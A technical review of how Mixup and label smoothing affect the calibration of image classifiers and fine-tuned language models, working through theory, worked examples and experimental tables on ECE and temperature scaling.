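On average, Mixup shrinks each image towards the average image and each label towards the average label. Each individual blend differs from this shrunken example by random noise with mean zero, so the Mixup loss is exactly the ordinary loss on the shrunken examples with this noise added.

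When the Mixup parameter $\beta$ is 1, $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so $\bar\theta=0.75$. If the $K$ classes are equally common, $\bar y$ is the uniform distribution and the shrunken label is $0.75\,y_i+0.25/K$ for each class, which is label smoothing with $\alpha=0.25$. In general, $\alpha=1-\bar\theta$, which is 0.06 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.10 at $\beta=0.2$ and 0.16 at $\beta=0.4$.

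Take a cat photograph with four equally common classes and $\beta=1$. One of its pixels has brightness 200, and the training average for that pixel is 120. A particular blend takes 70% of this photograph and 30% of a truck photograph in which the same pixel has brightness 40:

| | Pixel | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunken example | 180 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
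| Noise | −28 | −0.1125 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | +0.2375 |
| Blend | 152 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The noise moves the image towards the truck and the label towards "truck" together. Label smoothing combined with independent image noise would lack this link. Carratino and colleagues approximate the effect of this linked noise with a second-order expansion of the loss. One of the resulting penalties pulls the network's response to small changes in the image towards that of a linear model. This penalty fades when the network is almost certain of its prediction, but the shrunken labels discourage such certainty and so keep the penalty active.

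They also prove that the label shrinkage spreads out predictions, at least for linear classifiers. Entropy measures this spread and is zero when all the probability is on one class. The average entropy of the predictions on the training set is at least $\bar\theta$ times its value under hard labels plus $(1-\bar\theta)$ times the entropy of $\bar y$. With ten balanced classes and $\beta=1$, the second term alone is $0.25\ln 10$, or about 0.58.

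The network learns to map shrunken images to shrunken labels, so Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking each test image too and then undoing the shrinkage in the output. With balanced classes, undoing it amounts to dividing the logits by $\bar\theta$. This is temperature scaling, with $T=0.75$ at $\beta=1$, and it needs no held-out data. The division only roughly reverses the shrinkage, because the shrinkage applies to probabilities and the correction to logits. With ten classes and $\beta=1$, a prediction that matches the shrunken label has a confidence of 0.775. Dividing the logits raises this to 0.915, whereas an exact inverse would give 1.

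On ImageNet, the correction cut ECE from 7.1% to 2.8% at $\beta=0.5$ but raised it from 2.4% to 2.9% at $\beta=0.25$. On corrupted copies of the images, it raised ECE at both settings, for example from 7.9% to 11.0% at $\beta=0.5$. The correction assumes that test images resemble the training images, and on the corrupted ones the lower confidence it removes had kept ECE down. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, blame the label shrinkage for the worse calibration they usually found in Mixup networks after temperature scaling.

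### A Gaussian model where Mixup lowers ECE

The decomposition explains why Mixup lowers confidence, but whether this improves calibration depends on how often the predictions are right. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, study data simple enough to work this out. There are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Their inputs form two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same known spread (here set to 1). The classifier estimates $\mu$ from $N$ training examples by the average $\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i$, and gives class 1 the probability

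$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\mu\cdot x}}$$

If $\hat\mu$ were equal to $\mu$, these probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. But the estimate has some error in every dimension, and the squared length of the total error is about $d/N$. Among inputs with the same value of $\hat\mu\cdot x$, the true probability of class 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r\,\hat\mu\cdot x}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad r\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d/N}$$

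Since $r$ is below 1, the classifier is overconfident, and the problem grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples.

Mixup applies the same averaging formula to blended examples. The result is $(1-t)\hat\mu$ plus a term that vanishes in large samples, where $t$ is the average of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. For the usual Beta($\beta,\beta$) distribution, $t=\beta/(2\beta+1)$, which is 1/3 at $\beta=1$. With this setting, Mixup multiplies $\hat\mu\cdot x$ by 2/3, whereas perfect calibration requires a factor of $r$. The table shows the effect, for $\|\mu\|=1$, on a prediction whose confidence is 0.90 without Mixup.

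| $d/N$ | $r$ | True probability | Confidence without Mixup | Confidence with Mixup, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The main theorem assumes that $d/N$ lies between two positive constants, that $\|\mu\|$ is bounded and that $d$ and $N$ are both large. Then, with high probability, some Beta distribution for $\lambda$ gives a lower ECE than training without Mixup. A companion theorem covers the top row of the table: when $d/N$ is close enough to zero, any fixed Beta distribution makes ECE worse. (The proof of the main theorem treats $t$ as free to take any value up to 1, though $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ never exceeds 1/2. The result survives, because any smaller reduction that doesn't overshoot $r$ also lowers ECE.)

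Zhang, Deng and colleagues extended the theorem to inputs that a nonlinear function generates from Gaussian variables, provided the classifier can learn to approximately invert that function. They also trained fully connected networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and sometimes raised it in small ones, which is consistent with the theory.

However, the theorem compares the classifiers only before temperature scaling. Multiplying every logit by 2/3 is the same as temperature scaling with $T=1.5$. With enough held-out data, temperature scaling of the original classifier would give $T=1/r$, which is the exact correction for any $d/N$. Temperature scaling of the Mixup classifier would give the same probabilities, apart from the vanishing term. Mixup's only advantage in this model is therefore that it needs no held-out data, and this advantage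 depends on choosing a suitable $\beta$.

The theorem also has a version for shifted data, in which the test clouds are centred at $\mu'$ and $-\mu'$ instead. Mixup, with a suitable Beta distribution, still lowers ECE if

$$(\mu'-\mu)\cdot\mu\le\frac{d}{2N}$$

With $\|\mu\|=1$ and $d/N=0.5$, this condition lets the two centres move up to 25% further apart along the line between them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues describe it as a limit on the size of the shift, but it doesn't stop the centres from moving closer together. A smaller distance between the centres makes the classes harder to separate and the original classifier even more overconfident, so lowering its confidence still helps.

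This result is about calibration under shift, not OOD detection, because every shifted input still belongs to one of the two known classes. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. Under the same model, Mixup would therefore give the same AUROC for OOD detection as ordinary training in large samples, whatever the OOD inputs were.

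### Overlapping classes

In the Gaussian model, one temperature can correct every prediction. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) describes data for which no single temperature can. In its simplest example, the inputs are points on a line. Class A might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 0.5 to 1.5, so an input between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely to be either. The other classes form similar pairs far away, for $K$ classes in total.

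The analysis covers hard-label networks that classify every training example correctly by a wide margin, give all the wrong classes similar logits, and have logits that change little close to a training example. Near an A example in the overlap, such a network gives A a probability close to 1 and gives B about the same low probability as a class at the far end of the line.

Suppose there are 100 classes, and the logits near this example are 20 for A and 0 for everything else. The true probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The best temperature for this input is 4.35, which lowers the probability of A to 0.5. But it spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 99 classes, so B gets only 0.005. No temperature can make B more likely than the 98 irrelevant classes, because they all have the same logit.

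Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by the KL divergence, which is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for every class. They prove that with substantial overlap this error grows at least in proportion to $\ln K$, even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses the temperature. Uniform guessing has an error of the same order. KL divergence is a stricter standard than ECE. In the example with 100 classes, the confidence of 0.5 is correct after scaling and only the rest of the distribution is wrong, so a network can have a high KL divergence and still have a low ECE.

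Mixup helps because it also trains the network on the points between examples. Suppose classes A and B overlap on a line. A point in the overlap lies between many pairs of nearby examples, and both classes contribute substantially to the blends at that point. The prediction that minimizes the Mixup loss therefore gives both classes a substantial probability.

This argument fails in higher dimensions, because the line segments between pairs of examples fill no volume and the loss doesn't constrain the model in most of the space. Chidambaram and Ge therefore modify Mixup to blend $d+1$ examples for $d$-dimensional inputs. In a plane this means three examples, whose blends fill a triangle. They blend only examples that are fairly close together and not nearly in line. They also assume that classes which don't overlap are far apart and that the blends cover almost all likely inputs. The error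 then stays below a constant that depends neither on the number of classes nor on the amount of overlap, so calibration is reasonably good but not perfect.

A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the modified method would have to blend 3,073 photographs at a time. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two is enough for real neural networks, because their structure already limits how they behave between examples.

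Overlap alone doesn't guarantee that Mixup helps. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with only two inputs, −1 and 1, where the label is positive a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. Ordinary logistic regression reproduces these frequencies exactly, but Mixup with $\beta=1$ doesn't, because the average label of the blends changes linearly between the two inputs and a logistic curve can't fit a straight line. The harm is tiny. If the two inputs are equally common, the best Mixup prediction at 1 is about 0.748 instead of 0.75. But the example shows that the benefit in the theorem depends on hard-label training having memorised individual labels.

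To test their theory on images, Chidambaram and Ge created overlap with label noise. They paired each class with another and gave some of its training images the other class's label. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with temperature scaling for the hard-label network only:

| Labels changed | Test cross-entropy, hard labels | Test cross-entropy, Mixup | ECE, hard labels | ECE, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
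| 0% | 2.01 | 0.82 | 22.6% | 7.1% |
| 25% | 3.21 | 1.31 | 35.4% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 | 55.4% | 17.6% |

Mixup looks far better, but the temperature scaling in this experiment seems to have gone wrong. At a very high temperature, every class gets probability 0.1 and the cross-entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, whatever the labels are. A well-fitted temperature should therefore not leave the loss much above 2.30, but the reported loss is 5.95. Across all the datasets and noise levels, scaling reduced the hard-label loss by only 8% to 10%, about the reduction a temperature of 1.1 would give for an extremely overconfident network. Chidambaram and Ge attribute the small effect of scaling on ECE to their training recipe, which used no data augmentation or weight decay and continued to zero training error. That may explain the severe overconfidence, but not a loss above 2.30 after scaling. The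 experiment is good evidence that Mixup reduces overconfidence in networks that memorise noisy labels, but weak evidence that temperature scaling couldn't have done the same.

### Deep networks on nearly separable images

Most photographs in the standard benchmarks clearly show one class, so the classes hardly overlap and the theorem of Chidambaram and Ge implies little about them. The Gaussian theorem doesn't directly describe deep networks either, because its classifier computes an average instead of minimising a loss. In that model, $d$ is both the number of input dimensions and the number of parameters. If $d/N$ simply meant parameters per training example, Mixup should help any modern network on CIFAR-10, because such networks have millions of parameters and the dataset has 50,000 training images.

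Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found otherwise with an 18-layer network. Mixup raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 95.6%, but also raised its ECE from 3.3% to 14.0%. On test images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions, where the network without Mixup was only 75% accurate, Mixup lowered ECE from 17.6% to 12.4%.

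The decomposition offers a likely explanation, because the strength of the label shrinkage depends on $\beta$ and not on how overconfident the network would otherwise be. The network had little overconfidence to remove on clean images, so the shrinkage that helped on corrupted images probably left it underconfident on clean ones.

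## Calibration experiments that measure the network as trained

In theory, soft labels lower ECE only when the network would otherwise be overconfident, and only if they don't lower its confidence too far. The simplest test is to train the same network once with hard labels and once with soft labels, then compare the two networks' ECE on test data without adjusting their confidence after training.

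### Label smoothing at one strength

Müller and colleagues ran this comparison on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation:

| Task | Network | $\alpha$ | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.05 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| Translation | Transformer | 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.9% |

In the translation task, the network predicts the next word piece given the correct start of the sentence. Smoothing improved translation quality and ECE but worsened the cross-entropy on the correct word pieces. ECE can improve while cross-entropy worsens because ECE uses only the probability of the top-ranked word piece, whereas cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct word piece even when it is ranked lower.

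All three hard-label networks had a sizeable ECE, and the table gives only one smoothing strength for each. We can't tell from it how smoothing affects a less overconfident network, or how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters.

### How ECE changes with smoothing strength

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, varied $\alpha$ over a wide range, using a 29-layer ResNeXt on the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer ResNeXt on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE for most of their settings, and an asterisk marks the $\alpha$ that gave the highest accuracy.

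| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 3.1% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 13.8% | – |
| 0.1 | 8.8% | 20.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 29.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 25.3% | 24.3% | 10.6%* |
| 0.4 | 34.7%* | 41.1% | 12.8% |
| 0.9 | 75.6% | 69.5%* | – |

On ImageNet, ECE falls and then rises again. The best value is at $\alpha=0.1$, and by $\alpha=0.3$ the whole gain has gone. On the CIFAR datasets, even the weakest smoothing made calibration worse. (The 24.3% for CIFAR-100 at $\alpha=0.3$ breaks an otherwise steady rise and looks like noise or a misprint.)

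The smoothing strength that gives the best accuracy can give very poor calibration. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.4$ raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% but also raised ECE from 3.1% to 34.7%. On CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.9$ raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.2%. At that strength, the smoothed label gives the correct class a probability of only 0.109, and the trained network's average confidence was about 9%.

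### Underconfidence

A network is underconfident at confidence $p$ if more than a fraction $p$ of its predictions at that confidence are correct, in the definition used by Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*. ECE doesn't record the direction of an error, but accuracy often reveals it. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the overconfident bins satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{overconfident } m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\;\le\;1-\text{accuracy}$$

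Overconfidence can contribute at most $1-\text{accuracy}$ to ECE, so any ECE beyond that must come from underconfidence. With $\alpha=0.4$ on CIFAR-10, overconfidence can account for at most 5.1 of the 34.7 points. Hu, Jin and colleagues measured 14.0% ECE for a Mixup network with 95.6% accuracy, which must also be mostly underconfidence, since overconfidence can account for at most 4.4 points.

Even the usual $\alpha=0.1$ is too much smoothing for an easy dataset. With ten classes, the smoothed label gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, so a network that reproduces its labels and is right 95% of the time is underconfident by 4 points. Confidence tends to be even lower on new images. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found that label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ raised the ECE of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 8.9%, almost exactly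 the figure that Zhou and colleagues found with a different network.

The results on CIFAR-100 are harder to reconcile. Smoothing lowered ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% in Müller and colleagues' network, but raised it from 4.9% to 6.6% in Thulasidasan and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the second network was much less overconfident before smoothing and received twice as much of it. The rise from 9.4% to 13.8% at $\alpha=0.05$ in the sweep fits less well. If the 13.8% is underconfidence, average confidence fell by about 23 points relative to accuracy, whereas the same $\alpha$ lowered it by at most 17 points in the ResNet-56. The networks and training recipes both differ, and the published figures don't show which difference is responsible.

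Underconfidence causes practical problems. Bahavan and colleagues give the example of a clinic that uses a classifier's confidence to decide whether to accept its diagnosis or refer the case to a specialist. An underconfident classifier would refer many cases that it had diagnosed correctly. They also object that label smoothing softens every training label by the same amount, even though a network can be overconfident on some examples and underconfident on others.

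Even a network that fits smoothed labels perfectly is underconfident, so more training data would not solve the problem. For this reason, *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) builds its calibration method on hard-label cross-entropy instead of label smoothing.

### Mixup and the choice of β

Thulasidasan and colleagues made the main early case for Mixup as a calibration method. They trained several convolutional networks on four small image datasets (STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST) and two larger networks on ImageNet. They also tested three text datasets, blending word embeddings instead of pixels. Mixup generally lowered ECE relative to hard labels, and often did better than label smoothing. On ImageNet, it beat label smoothing with a 101-layer network but not with a 50-layer one.

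Their results for an 18-layer network show how much depends on the Mixup parameter:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 95.1% | 2.3% | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, $\beta=0.4$ (0.5 on CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 1.9% | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, $\beta=1$ | 96.0% | 10.0% | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$ | 95.5% | 8.9% | 79.1% | 6.6% |

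Accuracy is nearly the same at both values of $\beta$, but at $\beta=1$ networks trained with Mixup are much worse calibrated than those trained with hard labels. At the better value, Mixup improves calibration only slightly, and the improvement on CIFAR-100 is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives an ECE of 4.7%, not 3.5%, for an 18-layer Mixup network with exactly the same accuracy. An ECE of 4.7% would mean almost no improvement.

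To separate overconfidence from underconfidence, they also computed an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error fell steadily as $\beta$ grew, while ECE was lowest for $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4 and then rose. The rise in ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, as with excessive label smoothing.

Mixup changes both the images and the labels, so either change could explain the better calibration. Blending images is a form of data augmentation, and a network that rarely sees the same image twice has less opportunity to memorise. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether this was enough by blending the images as usual but giving each blend the hard label of the image with the larger weight. The calibration benefit disappeared on several datasets and networks, so augmentation alone doesn't explain it.

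This ablation is good evidence that the soft label matters, but it also encourages overconfidence. A blend of 51% cat and 49% truck gets the label "cat" with probability 1, so the network learns to be certain about images that are almost evenly mixed. This could account for some of the lost benefit.

### Why a second study found the opposite

*On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020) repeated the comparison with residual, wide residual and densely connected networks, some of them over 100 layers deep. It added SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and two datasets of larger photographs, one of bird species and one of car models. For the birds and cars, training started from networks already trained on ImageNet. The table averages over all the paper's networks, and its last column is the limit of $1-\text{accuracy}$ for the Mixup networks.

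| Dataset | ECE, hard labels | ECE, Mixup | Most that overconfidence could contribute with Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| SVHN | 1.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Birds | 2.4% | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| Cars | 2.1% | 18.1% | 13.3% |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and Cars, the ECE with Mixup was higher than overconfidence alone could produce, so these networks were at least partly underconfident.

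Maroñas and colleagues suggest that their results differed because their networks were deeper, citing Guo and colleagues' finding that depth worsens calibration. This explanation is unconvincing because the deeper networks in that study were more overconfident, which should give Mixup more to correct. Also, the only network that Mixup did not help on CIFAR-100 was the comparatively shallow ResNet-18.

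The choice of dataset explains more, because the hard-label networks had an ECE of 11.6% on CIFAR-100 but no more than 3.4% on the other four datasets, where even a moderate drop in confidence would overshoot. The Mixup parameter probably contributed too. They used the original Mixup paper's settings for the datasets it covered and chose $\beta$ on validation data for the rest. The original paper's setting for CIFAR was $\beta=1$, which Thulasidasan and colleagues found to be much too strong. On the remaining datasets, a validation search guided by accuracy could easily have picked a value that was bad for calibration, as happened with $\alpha$ in label smoothing.

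They also have a more general objection, which applies however the numbers are explained. Mixup makes confidence change gradually between training examples, but doesn't account for how often each class occurs in a given region. Confidence becomes smoother and usually lower, but nothing ensures that it matches the frequency of correct predictions.

A recent test on a very overconfident network supports the same reading. In *ADC-RANet*, Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with eight exits. It can stop and give its answer at any exit where its confidence is high enough. With hard labels, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 48 percentage points at the fifth exit and 40 at the last. Mixup reduced these gaps to 21 and 11 points. The network was so overconfident with hard labels that mixup was unlikely to make it underconfident.

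### Fine-tuned language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on example requests and answers, tends to make it overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, with hard labels and with label smoothing ($\alpha=0.1$). The table gives the ECE for both on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

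| Model | Tuned on Alpaca | Tuned on Tulu 3 | Tuned on OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.4% → 9.4% | 9.6% → 2.8% | 7.1% → 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% → 7.3% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 3.8% → 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.3% → 12.5% | 34.1% → 2.0% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. ECE also fell in every comparison on two other benchmarks, although one pair of results on those benchmarks is identical to the last digit for Mistral and Gemma, probably because of a copying error.

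These gains are more consistent than those on images, even where the hard-label ECE was below 5%. One likely reason is that label smoothing allows higher confidence here than on images. Gemma 2 chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so a smoothed label gives each wrong token a probability of about 0.0000004. If each answer option is a single token and the test compares only the four options, a model that matched its smoothed labels would be over 99.999% confident in the right answer. Label smoothing still limits the logit gap, to 14.65 in this case, but it doesn't force the model to be underconfident on easy questions.

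Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped less in smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. They explain this by the number of features $D$ in the last layer. If the features and weights have bounded size, the largest possible logit gap grows only with $\sqrt D$. A model limited to a gap of 12 can reach at most 84% confidence with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only 39% with 256,000. A small model with a large vocabulary would therefore be unlikely to become overconfident, and smoothing can't help an underconfident model.

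Gemma 2 2B fits this theory poorly. It has few features and a very large vocabulary, yet it was the most overconfident model and improved the most with smoothing. The paper attributes this to Gemma 2's cap on its logits, but under the paper's formula, a tighter limit on the logits should make high confidence harder to reach. Gemma's result better fits a simpler pattern, in which smoothing reduces overconfidence most where it is greatest.

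A follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the benefit extends to languages that are rare or absent in the tuning data. It used translations of such exams into 29 and 42 languages. On the 42-language test, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 5.1% before tuning, 31.7% after tuning on OpenHermes with hard labels and 4.4% with smoothed ones. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing reduced the excess confidence.

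Some of the other gains were small. Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on the same data, reduced its calibration error only from 15.9% to 15.3% on the 29-language test. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 35.0%, so the two versions differed in much more than their confidence.

### Vision transformers

There is less evidence for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. Zhou and colleagues trained two of them on ImageNet and found that label smoothing raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.0% in the smaller one and to 79.5% in the larger, but they did not report ECE for either. Their training recipe also included Mixup, so even the networks trained without label smoothing learned from soft labels.

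According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Minderer and colleagues showed that vision transformers are better calibrated than convolutional networks to begin with. If so, the transformers have less overconfidence to remove, and a smoothing strength chosen for accuracy could leave them underconfident, as it did the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. This is a prediction based on the other experiments.

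### Confidence at a single setting

Uncorrected ECE is the right measure for someone who will use a network's confidence without adjusting it. It is less suitable for comparing training methods, because it depends heavily on whether each method happens to bring average confidence close to accuracy. Lowering $\alpha$ or $\beta$ or changing the dataset can reverse the methods' ranking.

A network can also have a low ECE without making useful predictions. Horowitz and Gal therefore choose their settings by cross-entropy on held-out data, which penalises both poor calibration and loss of information. Their training method encourages similar predictions for images with similar features. It compared least favourably with other methods on uncorrected ECE, but the ranking changed once they fitted a temperature to every network. The experiments above can't rule out a similar reversal for soft labels.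 In all three of Müller and colleagues' tasks, the hard-label network with temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than the network trained with label smoothing.

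## Calibration experiments that correct confidence after training or combine networks

It is fairer to compare networks trained on different labels by their calibration error after applying temperature scaling to each one. This can completely change how the networks rank.

Suppose two networks sort inputs into two classes, and each gets 90% of an easy half right and 70% of a hard half:

| | Confidence, easy half | Confidence, hard half | ECE |
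|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, as trained | 0.996 | 0.893 | 14.4% |
| Network A, $T=2.5$ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Network B, as trained | 0.82 | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| Network B, $T=0.97$ | 0.83 | 0.79 | 8.0% |

Network A is far too confident, but a single temperature corrects its confidence on both the easy and the hard half. Network B starts with a lower ECE, but temperature scaling doesn't reduce it, because the network should be more confident on the easy half and less confident on the hard half, and a temperature moves both in the same direction. In Wang and colleagues' terms, network A is less calibrated but more "calibratable".

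### Mixup before and after temperature scaling

Wang and colleagues ran this test on Mixup. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), with hard labels and with Mixup at $\beta=0.1$, 0.5 and 1, which gave 48 comparisons. To fit the temperature, they held out 10,000 images on Tiny-ImageNet and 5,000 on each of the other datasets.

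Before temperature scaling, Mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling with temperatures fitted on held-out images, it was worse in 39, better in 7 and tied in 2. The results were much the same with the temperatures that work best on the test images, so badly fitted temperatures don't explain why Mixup did worse. Across both sets of results, Mixup was worse in about 82% of cases.

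The table shows ECE before and after scaling for one network on CIFAR-10 and all four on CIFAR-100:

| Dataset, network | Hard labels | Mixup, $\beta=0.1$ | Mixup, $\beta=0.5$ | Mixup, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.0% → 0.79% | 2.2% → 1.07% | 6.3% → 1.15% | 11.5% → 0.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10.9% → 2.56% | 2.4% → 1.76% | 10.8% → 1.22% | 13.0% → 1.25% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 12.5% → 2.41% | 6.6% → 1.87% | 3.9% → 2.63% | 7.4% → 2.66% |
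| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 11.9% → 2.64% | 6.0% → 1.37% | 3.9% → 3.21% | 7.5% → 3.02% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-152 | 11.7% → 2.42% | 5.6% → 1.67% | 3.9% → 2.57% | 7.6% → 3.52% |

After correction, Mixup still gave better calibration on CIFAR-100 with all four networks at $\beta=0.1$, and with ResNet-18 at every $\beta$. The only other improvement was 0.01 points on Tiny-ImageNet. So mild Mixup can still help after correction, but in these results the benefit was mostly limited to CIFAR-100.

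The remaining differences are small. If a network is right on 95% of 10,000 test images, its accuracy is uncertain by about 0.2 points, so a single ECE gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points is weak evidence. The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) reports the same direction in an independent rerun with a 101-layer ResNet, where Mixup raised ECE after temperature scaling from 0.58% to 1.47% on CIFAR-10, from 1.82% to 2.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 1.62% to 1.93% on Tiny-ImageNet.

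The appendix to *On the Pitfall of Mixup* also reports cross-entropy on test images after scaling, which, unlike ECE, reflects accuracy as well as calibration. On both CIFAR datasets, cross-entropy with Mixup was equal to or lower than without it in every comparison. With ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, for example, it fell from 0.92 to 0.85 at $\beta=1$. Mixup made these networks more accurate, which outweighed their slightly worse calibration. But cross-entropy at $\beta=1$ rose on SVHN and with the two deeper networks on Tiny-ImageNet.

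### Which part of Mixup does the harm

Since Mixup amounts to shrinking images and labels towards their averages and adding linked noise, Wang and colleagues could test its parts separately by training with four altered versions. Two use soft labels. One of these applies only the shrinkage, and the other mixes the labels but not the images. The other two versions use hard labels. One blends only images of the same class, and the other blends any two images and keeps the label of one. The table gives the results for ResNet-110, with ECE after temperature scaling.

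| Training | Labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hard | 94.7% | 0.83% | 76.1% | 2.64% |
| Mixup, $\beta=1$ | Soft | 96.2% | 0.83% | 79.3% | 3.02% |
| Shrinkage only | Soft | 93.7% | 1.52% | 70.9% | 4.70% |
| Labels mixed, images not | Soft | 94.3% | 1.56% | 77.3% | 4.45% |
| Images blended within a class | Hard | 95.1% | 0.54% | 74.6% | 1.76% |
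| Images blended, one label kept | Hard | 95.4% | 0.50% | 76.7% | 1.93% |

The versions with soft labels have two to three times the ECE of those with hard labels. The shrinkage-only version is weak evidence on its own because it is trained on shrunken images and tested on ordinary ones, which probably explains much of its lost accuracy. The version that mixes only the labels has no such mismatch and performs about as badly, so the soft labels are the likely cause. Full Mixup performs better than either, which suggests that blending the images offsets some of the harm from soft labels.

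The evidence is weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where both hard-label versions had a slightly higher average ECE than ordinary training, and the label-mixing version had the lowest ECE of the six with ResNet-110.

Thulasidasan and colleagues had found that Mixup's calibration benefit often disappears when blended examples keep a hard label. The two results are consistent because that study measured networks before any correction to their confidence, when soft labels help by lowering it. Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, and after that only the soft labels' side effects remain.

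### Mixup inference in training

Hard labels on blended images improve calibration but give up most of Mixup's gain in accuracy. Wang and colleagues looked for a way to train on blends and still compare the network's output with hard labels. Their method starts from the assumption that the output for a blend is the same blend of the outputs for the two original images. Let $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ be two blends of images $a$ and $b$, in which $a$ has the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and let $f$ be the network's logits:

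$$f(\tilde x_1)=\lambda_1 f(a)+(1-\lambda_1)f(b) \qquad\qquad f(\tilde x_2)=\lambda_2 f(a)+(1-\lambda_2)f(b)$$

Solving these two equations recovers ("decouples") the logits of the originals:

$$f(a)=\frac{(1-\lambda_2)f(\tilde x_1)-(1-\lambda_1)f(\tilde x_2)}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2} \qquad\qquad f(b)=\frac{\lambda_1 f(\tilde x_2)-\lambda_2 f(\tilde x_1)}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

(The paper writes these in an equivalent form, except that its formula for $b$ mistakenly swaps the two blends.) If the cat logit is 8.4 for a blend with 80% of a cat photograph and 4.4 for a blend with 30% of it, the formulas give 10 for the cat photograph and 2 for the image blended with it.

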